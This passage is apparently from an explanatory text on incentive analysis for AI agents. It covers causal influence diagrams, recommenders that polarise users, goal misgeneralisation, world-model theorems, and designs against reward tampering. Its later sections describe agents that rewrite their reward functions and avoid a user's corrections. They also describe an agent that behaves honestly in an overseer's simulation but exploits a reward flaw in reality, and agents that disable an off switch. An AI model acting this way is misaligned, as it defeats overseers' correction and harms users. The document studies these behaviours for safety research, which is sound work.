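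Engineers might fit the predictor to data in which users' opinions stayed the same, as the redesign requires, or to ordinary records of which users clicked on what. In the ordinary records, users who started out moderate and saw a polarising post had become extreme by the time they clicked, so the predictor learns a click probability of 0.8 for polarising posts. The table shows what each version of the recommender does when posts affect opinions as usual, and when those effects are swapped and engineers refit the predictor to new data.

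| Data used for the click predictor | Usual effects | Effects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose opinions did not change | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 |
| Users whose opinions the posts had changed | polarising, 0.8 against 0.5 | calm, 0.8 against 0.6 |

The recommender in the bottom row shows whichever posts make people extreme, like the original system that earned actual clicks. It gains nothing from changing the current user's opinion, because the predictor's numbers are already fixed. But it chooses its posts because earlier users changed their opinions and then clicked more. The adaptation test detects this, but the test for an instrumental control incentive does not, because it holds the predictor fixed.

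Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had the safer kind of predictor in mind, but note that fitting a predictor to past user data is common. They conclude that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, because the same graph can support different conclusions.

### When to trust a diagram

They propose trusting an incentive analysis only if decisions alone have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. The click predictor fitted to influenced users fails this condition because its predictions respond to the way posts change opinions. The diagram in which the critic is the only agent also fails, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's even though the diagram doesn't treat the actor's choice as a decision.

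Checking the condition by experiment takes a lot of work. The redesigned recommender's diagram has five variables: the user's original opinion, the model of that opinion, the post, the changed opinion and the reward. Four of these are not decisions, and the mechanism of each might respond to any of the other four mechanisms, so there are sixteen possible arrows, any one of which would disqualify the diagram. To test for the arrow from opinion change to predicted clicks, an experimenter would have to change how posts affect opinions, collect new data and refit the predictor. An engineer who knows how the predictor was built can often rule arrows in or out without an experiment, but this requires investigating the history of each component as well as its inputs and outputs.

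The condition also excludes many systems of practical interest. A website that regularly refits its click predictor to its own users' behaviour will normally fail it. Kenton and colleagues say that it is often reasonable to assume independent mechanisms. That seems right for physical processes and fixed code, but much less so for a reward learned from people whom the system can influence. They suggest that incentive analysis might be extended to dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work. For now, a designer whose diagram fails the condition has to use more demanding tests, and loses the main advantage of the graphical method, which is that designers can use it before training anything.

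The check on whether a diagram is trustworthy also depends on which variables the analyst chose. If the analyst leaves the changed opinion out of the model, its mechanism goes too, along with the arrow that disqualified the diagram. The smaller diagram may then pass the check, but it can no longer answer questions about changes of opinion.

### Leaving variables out

Omitting a variable can also change the roles of those that remain. If we leave out a utility, its parents become utilities in its place. If we leave out a decision, its children become decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives either correct or incorrect readings. The result depends on which of these variables the modeller includes:

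| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

These results are compatible because the modellers use the same name for different mechanisms. They agree that if people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would produce a different thermometer. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the process that turns blueprints into thermometers, and this process doesn't change with the scale. When the model leaves the blueprint out, the thermometer's mechanism covers everything that determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's response to the new scale. A modeller who included only the thermometer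 would find no agent, because the model would contain no other mechanism for the thermometer's mechanism to respond to.

If the model of the original recommender leaves out clicks, the user's opinion becomes a utility. Extreme opinions then appear to be the system's goal, when they are really only a means to clicks. But the model still shows that the system would choose different posts if calm posts were the ones that made people extreme. Leaving out clicks therefore doesn't change the answer to whether the system steers opinions, but a designer who wants to know why it does so needs to include clicks in the model.

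Modelling a system in less detail can reveal an agent as well as hide one. With the gambling machine from the discussion of adaptation, the algorithms report an error if each round has its own variables. When we merge the rounds, they identify the choice of arm as a decision and the reward as a utility. With the actor and critic, dropping the critic's estimates let us apply the test for incentives and get the right result. There is no general guide to how much detail to keep. Kenton and colleagues warn that this choice may affect whether the algorithms find any agents, and they leave a fuller study to later work.

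### Rules for choosing the frame

Some frames are worse than others, and Kenton and colleagues offer advice on avoiding the bad ones:

- Include the aspects of the environment that matter, either because an agent might use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves.
- Make it clear how to measure and set each variable, and how to do the same for its mechanism.
- Give each variable a list of values that covers every possibility without overlap.
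- Don't include two variables if a value of one logically rules out a value of the other.
- Decide which variables are mechanisms, and don't draw a policy as if it were an ordinary variable.

Some of this advice does rule out models. For instance, a model can't have one variable for the post shown and another for whether the post is polarising, because nobody could set the post to a calm one and also set it to be polarising. The need for clear measurement is harder to meet. "The user's opinion" might mean answers to a survey or the kind of posts the user shares, and a recommender could change one without changing the other. But all the thermometer models in the table satisfy the rules, and the modeller still has to decide what matters enough to include.

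*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions another possible rule, choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, but only recommends it for further research. This rule would discourage pointless frames, though two frames can predict equally well.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, who derives the utilities in a diagram from its causal structure. He defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as the value that $x$ adds when we already have $y$:

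$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

His condition is that once we know a variable's direct effects, its added value doesn't depend on any other variable, except possibly its own causes. Suppose an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug should consider the risk factor. But if we know that the drug relieved the symptoms and caused no reaction, the risk factor doesn't affect how much value the drug adds.

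Vassend proves that this condition follows from three assumptions, two of which draw on causal decision theory, the view that we should judge an act by its causal effects. When the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, where $\mathrm{Ch}(X_i)$ stands for the direct effects of $X_i$:

$$u(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_i u(X_i \mid \mathrm{Ch}(X_i))$$

He turns this into a procedure for drawing an influence diagram. For every variable whose term isn't always zero, the modeller adds a utility node, with arrows into it from the variable and each of its direct effects. Two modellers who start with the same causal graph and list of valued variables will therefore draw the same utility nodes.

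The diagram depends on that list, though. If the recommender values only clicks, its diagram has one utility node, with an arrow from clicks. If it also values extreme opinions, the diagram has a second utility node, with arrows from opinion and clicks. For a trained system, we usually want to find out which diagram is right, but the procedure takes that answer as an input. The condition is also a standard for rational preferences, which a trained network may not meet.

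The causal graph is also an input, and it has to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. Vassend calls this a "tentative modeling assumption". Someone might think that the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with their medication, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. They would have to add the side effect to the graph, give it a value, and revise the terms for the juice and the medication. All the other terms would stay the same, so a modeller who finds that a graph is too small knows exactly what to reconsider.

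But Vassend's procedure doesn't help with the click predictors. Whether engineers fit the predictor to influenced or uninfluenced users, the causal graph of the ordinary variables is the same, and so is the diagram it produces. To distinguish the two systems, we would need to include the mechanisms, but their graphs can contain cycles, which his theory doesn't yet cover.

These proposals narrow the choice of frame but don't eliminate it. They rule out some diagrams as mistakes, and experiments rule out others, such as the one that treats the critic as the only agent. The remaining frames can still give different verdicts, mostly because they correspond to different questions. For example, the website controls users' opinions even though the component that picks the tone doesn't. A regulator worried about those opinions should ask about the website.

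## Whether the agent is the trained network or the training process

A thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets cold. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat therefore fails the adaptation test, which a system passes only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues accept both results and apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the network's weights are fixed, its policy generally can't respond to a change in what its actions do, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a new policy. By their definition, the training process is an agent and the trained network usually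 isn't.

They admit that having to examine how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is plausible for the recommender. Its network shows polarising posts because those posts earned more clicks during training, so we have to look at training to explain its choices.

However, the same move can turn almost any tool into part of an agent. If a plumber picks a rock because it fits a pipe, the plumber and the rock together pass the test, but we learn nothing new about the rock. Also, a recommender's training may be over by the time people use it. An auditor who wants to know how it will behave next month needs an answer about the network, and the network may not have the goal that its training rewarded.

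### What training selects for

Incentive analysis describes optimal policies for a training task. Suppose moderate users click calm posts with probability 0.5 and polarising posts with probability 0.4, while extreme users click either with probability 0.8. Polarising posts make users extreme, which raises the click probability to 0.8, so the task creates an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

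Two different networks could be optimal here. One follows a fixed rule of showing angry posts. The other predicts how each post will change the user and picks the post that leads to the most clicks. Both show the same posts throughout training, so the reward does not favor either. If posts stopped affecting opinions, calm posts would do better, but only the second network would switch to them, and only if it learned of the change. The incentive is a property of the task, so it is the same for both networks.

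The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a general version of this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In many common training methods, reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the weights after an action, and the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish, so the training doesn't necessarily make the robot want the button pressed.

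In the same year, Langosco and colleagues showed in experiments that networks could pursue something other than what their training rewarded, which the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. One example was the CoinRun agent described earlier, which ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. Another agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it still headed for that corner after the experimenters moved the cheese. The agents kept their skills in jumping over obstacles and finding their way through a maze.

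CoinRun also shows that the result of the adaptation test depends on whether the agent is taken to be the network or the training process. If the experimenters moved the coin and retrained, the new network would learn to go to the new location. The test would therefore correctly identify the coin as the goal of the training process. But anyone who used that result to predict the original network's behaviour would wrongly expect the network to turn towards a moved coin.

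More varied training helped in CoinRun, where the original training never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, but designers can only vary the things they think of. Turner's argument doesn't show that networks never pursue reward. A network that did so could perform just as well in training, and a system that searches for actions with high predicted reward is designed to pursue that prediction.

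### When a fixed network can adapt

A network with fixed weights can still adapt its behaviour to a change in its environment if its input contains information about that change. The prompt might describe the change, or the network might infer it from a record of recent events.

Suppose a frozen recommender receives a log of recent clicks and occasionally tries each kind of post. With the click probabilities above, polarising posts earn 0.8 and calm posts 0.5. If an engineer swaps their effects on opinion, calm posts earn 0.8 and polarising posts 0.4. The log will soon show this, and the network may switch to calm posts without retraining. If it never tried calm posts, the log would show that polarising posts were earning less but not that calm posts were now better.

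Whether this network passes the adaptation test depends on how we model the log. If the log is one of the network's observations, its decision rule is the mapping from logs to posts. That mapping hasn't changed, so the network fails. A mouse that follows visible cheese fails for the same reason, since its rule doesn't change when the cheese moves. If we instead treat each day as a separate episode and leave the log out, the rule for choosing a day's posts responds to the effects of posts, so the network passes.

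In their gambling-machine example, Kenton and colleagues count a fixed algorithm as adaptive only after leaving its first round out of the graph. A network with fixed weights that reads a log could therefore have the same mechanised graph as a network whose weights engineers update every night. For predicting behaviour, which changes the system responds to and how quickly matter more than whether its weights are fixed.

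### What a network must know to adapt without retraining

We can learn what a system knows about its environment by finding the point at which its decision changes. Suppose an experimenter offers the mouse on the ice a guaranteed reward for staying in the middle square, measured as a fraction of the cheese's value. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it goes right, so it should refuse a reward of 0.6 and accept 0.8. If it stops going right at exactly 0.70, we can infer that probability from its choices, even if nothing in its brain explicitly represents the number.

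A second experiment reveals more. The experimenter tells the mouse that the cheese is certainly on the right and repeats the offers. If the mouse now switches at 0.75, that is its chance of keeping its footing. The chance $q$ that the cheese is normally on the right then follows from the first experiment:

$$0.70 = 0.75q + 0.25(1-q), \qquad q = 0.9$$

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the paper introduced earlier, Richens and Everitt prove their theorem with switching points like these. They consider an agent that makes one decision and has a utility function known to the experimenter. The experimenter can change the environment through local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables. Examples are fixing the value, shifting it or swapping yes for no. The experimenter can also mix interventions by applying each with some probability.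 The agent knows which change has occurred and must respond without retraining. The theorem has two further assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any other variable that affects the utility.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.

Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, the agent's optimal policies reveal the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions involve exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes another's spread but not its average, and so never affects expected utility.

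The mouse on the ice breaks the first assumption because its choice affects its position, which affects whether it eats. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. We can satisfy the assumption by removing the ice, so that the mouse always reaches the square it chooses. We also add a lamp, which the mouse can't see. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.6 when it is off.

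The theorem uses the mixing experiment described earlier instead of payments. In that experiment, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in a fraction $m$ of episodes. If the cheese would otherwise be on the right with probability $p$, the mouse should switch to going left at $m = 1 - 1/(2p)$.

| Lamp | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Fraction at which the mouse switches |
|---|---|---|
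| Experimenter turns it on | 0.90 | 4/9 |
| Experimenter turns it off | 0.60 | 1/6 |
| Experimenter leaves it alone | 0.75 | 1/3 |

The first two switching points differ, so the lamp affects where the cheese is. We can use the third to work out how often the lamp is normally on. If it is on with probability $l$, then $0.9l + 0.6(1-l) = 0.75$, so $l = 0.5$. The general proof solves for one unknown probability at a time in this way, working backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to their causes.

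These choices show more than a correlation between the lamp and the cheese's location. If the cheese's location controlled the lamp, the two could be just as strongly correlated, but setting the lamp would not move the cheese, and the mouse would switch at 1/3 whether the lamp was on or off.

No real system is optimal after every change, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with some regret, the shortfall from the best attainable expected utility. If the regret is at most a small amount $\delta$, we can still recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, but we may miss weak causal links. For example, if the lamp only changed the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.85 to 0.90, a mouse with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch at $m = 0.4$ in both cases. The method leaves out any arrow it can't confirm, so it never adds a false one. In simulations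 of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, Richens and Everitt recovered causal models from suboptimal policies.

They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy after any of these changes, and for other utilities that depend on the same variables. The ability to adapt and the causal model therefore carry the same information.

Where that information is stored depends on how the system adapts. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't try out random decisions, so they must already know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms. A fixed network that adapts well when told of a change must likewise already contain the relevant causal knowledge. If engineers retrain the network after each change, however, the knowledge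 can come from the new data. Each retrained network may then contain knowledge of only its current environment, even though the training process passes the adaptation test.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Another theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system can't learn to achieve many multi-step goals without learning how its environment works. In this theorem, a "world model" is an estimate of $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

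The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and eventually reach from any other, and its probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a place and then taking a particular action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. We can then estimate the probabilities from its choices with an error of at most

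$$|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent two ways to succeed. Suppose the mouse can return to the middle after each step on the ice. We tell it to step right 100 times and either keep its footing more than $k$ times or keep it at most $k$ times. It must signal with its first move which goal it is aiming for. A mouse that keeps its footing 75% of the time should aim for "more than $k$" when $k$ is 74 or less, and for "at most $k$" when $k$ is 75 or more, so the value of $k$ at which it switches goals reveals the probability of 0.75.

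For a true probability of 0.75 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the bound is 0.06 at depth 101. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success, the bound is 0.09 at that depth and 0.03 at depth 1,001. An agent that often fails at very long tasks may therefore still need an accurate model.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need to learn any of these probabilities. Its choices can show that one action is more likely than another to produce some outcome, but they put no limits on either probability.

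The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model in simple environments, though it doesn't show that this holds for large networks.

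*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly. This version requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent choosing between the two alternatives by coin toss would still get at least half the best possible chance of success.

The extension also covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, even if all states look the same to them. In the proof, the agent can achieve its goals by wandering at random, so it needs knowledge only for the first move. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent also has to be quick.

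Another result in the same paper needs far fewer goals. The experimenter asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The mouse should prefer the goal of keeping its footing four times in a row to the goal of slipping once, because the chances are 0.32 and 0.25. The chance of keeping its footing five times in a row is only 0.24, so it should then prefer the goal of slipping once. These two choices alone show that its chance of keeping its footing on each try is between about 0.72 and 0.76.

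An agent can meet the conditions of these later theorems and still fail the adaptation test. It might pursue every goal well on ordinary ice but not change its behaviour when told that somebody has gritted the ice. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two features of the environment change together at each step, an agent can pursue any goal by knowing how often each combination occurs. It needs to know which feature causes the other only if somebody might intervene on one of them.

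### Applying the theorems to real networks

Nobody knows whether a large network has low regret under all the changes the 2024 theorem requires, including interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. Good performance on familiar tasks therefore doesn't show that a network contains an accurate causal model of its users.

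Bellot and colleagues' work on the limits of prediction, described earlier, shows how little such performance can reveal. In a simple version using the mouse on the ice, suppose two mice can tell whether they ate, but never where they ended up or where the cheese was. One concluded that it keeps its footing with probability 0.75 and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The other concluded that these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.1. Both expect to eat with probability 0.70 if they go right and 0.30 if they go left, so their beliefs fit all their experience and they always make the same choice. They even switch at the same payment. But if we tell both that the cheese is now certainly on the right, the first goes right and the second goes left, because it expects to slip.

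The theorems assume that we can see how the agent responds to many changes or pursues many goals. Bellot and colleagues ask what we can predict from its behaviour in the original conditions, which is usually all an auditor has before deployment, so their results do not conflict with the theorems.

The theorems also assume that we already know the agent's goal, so we can't use them to find out whether a network pursues what its training rewarded. Suppose the mouse dislikes walking on ice enough to cancel out a tenth of the cheese's value. It will accept a payment of 0.60 to stay put. An experimenter who thinks it cares only about cheese will conclude that it puts its chance of eating at 0.60, when it actually puts it at 0.70. Someone who assumed that the CoinRun agent wanted coins would make a similar mistake about what it knew.

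Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that a policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Looking inside a network can provide some evidence of whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions unlike those in training. This shows that the network used its representation of the board, though not that it planned its moves or had a goal.

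For a deployed network, an auditor can measure regret on the changes that matter, but small errors can combine. Suppose we know only that the original mouse comes within 0.05 of the best expected utility in both payment experiments. Each switching point could then be wrong by 0.05, and our estimate of the chance that the cheese is on the right could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

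## Designs that remove the incentive to influence reward, users or overseers

A designer might try to prevent influence rather than detect it, by changing the objective so that the agent has no incentive to influence users, overseers or the reward itself. Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks was one such change, but the recommender still polarised its users. Researchers disagree about how much these redesigns achieve. The harm may continue as a by-product, and a network trained on the safer objective may learn to pursue a different one.

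### Tampering with the reward

A reinforcement learning system receives the reward its program computes, whether or not that is the reward its designers intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent could make the computed reward differ from the intended one. It could change the reward function, either by rewriting the code or by influencing the people whose feedback trains the function. Or it could corrupt the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination.

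We give the reward function its own node to represent the first kind of tampering. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at step $t$, so that the reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, which is the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent can also earn reward by changing the settings of the reward function, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function because of this second path.

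For input tampering, the reward function receives an observation $O_t$ instead of the state. Another node, $\Theta^O_t$, represents how states produce observations, and the problematic path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts by giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect everything.

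### Judging plans by the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, for programs able to rewrite their own code. At step $k$, the agent evaluates all future states with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

In the grid, the agent can still flip the diamond setting to +1, but it counts every future diamond as −1 when it compares plans, so flipping the setting doesn't make diamonds worth collecting. The diagram no longer has an arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards that the first action is chosen to maximise.

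A longer path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, may remain. The agent's future reward function determines its future actions, but its current function is used to evaluate the results. If the user corrects the settings, the agent will later remove the rocks to make room for diamonds, which is a bad outcome under the current settings. An agent that anticipates this has an incentive to preserve its current reward function. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

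Everitt and colleagues argue that preservation is the only incentive such an agent can have on its reward function, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
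- The reward function scores states of the world, and not its own future settings.

Designers can also remove the incentive to preserve the reward function, by making the agent plan as if the current one would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. In the grid, this agent has no reason to avoid the user, seek the correction or step on the special squares. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds only because the user is standing on its route. The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about resistance to their corrections.

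Designers can also have the agent learn its objective in a way that its actions can't bias. The agent might treat the user's behaviour as evidence about the intended reward, or it might work out which reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Either agent can plan ahead for corrections without resisting them. However, both still have an incentive to gather information, which could include interrogating the user by force. The first agent also needs the designers to specify how behaviour reflects intentions, and it can't learn from experience that they got this wrong. The second may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

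None of this prevents input tampering, because false observations can produce high reward from the current reward function as easily as from a future one. In a variant of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that designers compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent with an accurate model of the world would still represent the goal area as empty after taping up the pictures. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent encodes them. If (0.9, 0.1) used to mean that a diamond was probably there and now means that it probably isn't, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

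### Which learning algorithms ignore an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent anticipates or ignores a human who overrides its actions depends on the learning algorithm. The paper extends the Markov decision process with a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who inspects a network before letting it act.

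A common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent's best next action will actually take place. The override function $P_A$ does not appear in the equation, so Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

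A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. If the algorithm draws that action from the agent's own policy ("Virtual Sarsa"), the agent ignores overrides, as with Q-learning. If it uses the action actually carried out, including any override ("Empirical Sarsa"), the agent anticipates overrides of its future actions but not of its present action. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, so they adapt to every kind of override.

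Langlois and Everitt tested this in an environment where the agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other 10% of the time. In the simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, an overseer first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the task and the agent gets −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

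| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | does the task honestly | exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well in the overseer's simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward when it acts in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the algorithms with the lowest reward arguably preferable here, because the overseer catches the agents these algorithms produce every time and so learns of the flaw.

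An agent that ignores everything that alters its actions also ignores damage to itself, unless the designers can model the damage as part of the environment. In one grid, the agent could disable its off switch. In another, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

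Kenton and colleagues point out that ignoring an override is generally suboptimal in this kind of problem. Q-learning is therefore safe here because it fails to maximise reward when someone intervenes. The convergence proofs cover small problems in which the agent keeps a table of values and never stops trying every action in every state. An override can prevent some of those trials.

### Leaving a delicate variable out of the calculation

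Designers may want an agent to leave reward functions and users' opinions alone without having to specify what these should be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their examples include both of these and the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to influence deliberately.

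Their method rewards an action only for the effects that don't pass through the delicate part, $Z$. The designers pick a default action $\bar a$, and score each action $a$ by the total reward it would bring if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy for later actions, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is a nested counterfactual like the one in the definition of the control incentive. The agent's choice can't change $Z_{\bar a}$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

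Suppose an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. A designer can instead treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing them and taking the short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent calculates rewards with the person already in the river and takes the short way.

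Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way, so it earns 1.43 on average. If each push had carried a penalty of 11, this agent would have averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

In the recommender example, we treat the user's opinion as delicate and calm posts as the default. Rewards are then calculated as if the user stayed moderate, so they are the same as under predicted clicks, a design that Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of their method. If moderate users click polarising posts with probability 0.6, the system still shows those posts, because calm posts earn only 0.5, but if the probability is 0.4, it switches to calm posts. In this example, the new objective changes the system's behaviour only if the system was relying on opinions to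 shift.

The method requires designers to know which variables affect which, decide which of them are delicate, and observe the delicate ones at least partly. They must also estimate how the delicate variables would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, no experiment can establish these path-specific effects without further assumptions. The ordinary part of the next state affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate part, and experiments can't separate the two routes, though a simulator can.

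Without a good simulator, designers can estimate the delicate variable by extrapolating its usual trend or assuming it stays at its present value. Either estimate may give the wrong reward, but it still removes the control incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action.

### Harm that continues as a by-product

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Compared with ordinary training, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

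Removing the incentive stops the agent from systematically optimising the harm, but the harm can still occur. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random, even rough, handling. They call a state "stable" if side effects are unlikely to damage it, and claim safety only for stable states.

The reply has some force. Suppose the recommender has a third option, outrage posts, which also make users extreme. Moderate users click them with probability 0.3, and extreme users with probability 0.9. The original system would switch to outrage posts, since 0.9 is higher than 0.8. Under the path-specific objective, outrage posts earn 0.3, so the system never shows them and has no incentive to look for better ways of changing people.

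An agent with no control incentive can still change people very reliably if the content that attracts them also changes them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the posts a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also be the ones that radicalise them. If so, a system that gets better at finding interesting posts will do more harm. They note that it is hard to prove a state is stable, though one example can show that it isn't. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for an isolated reward function and for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. The assumption seems much safer for the reward function, since a recommender could put more consistent pressure on opinions than competing sources do.

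Designers can also measure the change in users directly and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of users' past choices to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet. They compared the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the user would develop if recommendations were random:

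$$D = \sum_t \left(G_t - G_t^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $G_t$ is the expected engagement at step $t$ with the items the user picks under the new recommender, and $G_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the expected engagement with the same items if the user had the safe preferences. The distance $D$ is therefore the engagement the system gets by changing the user.

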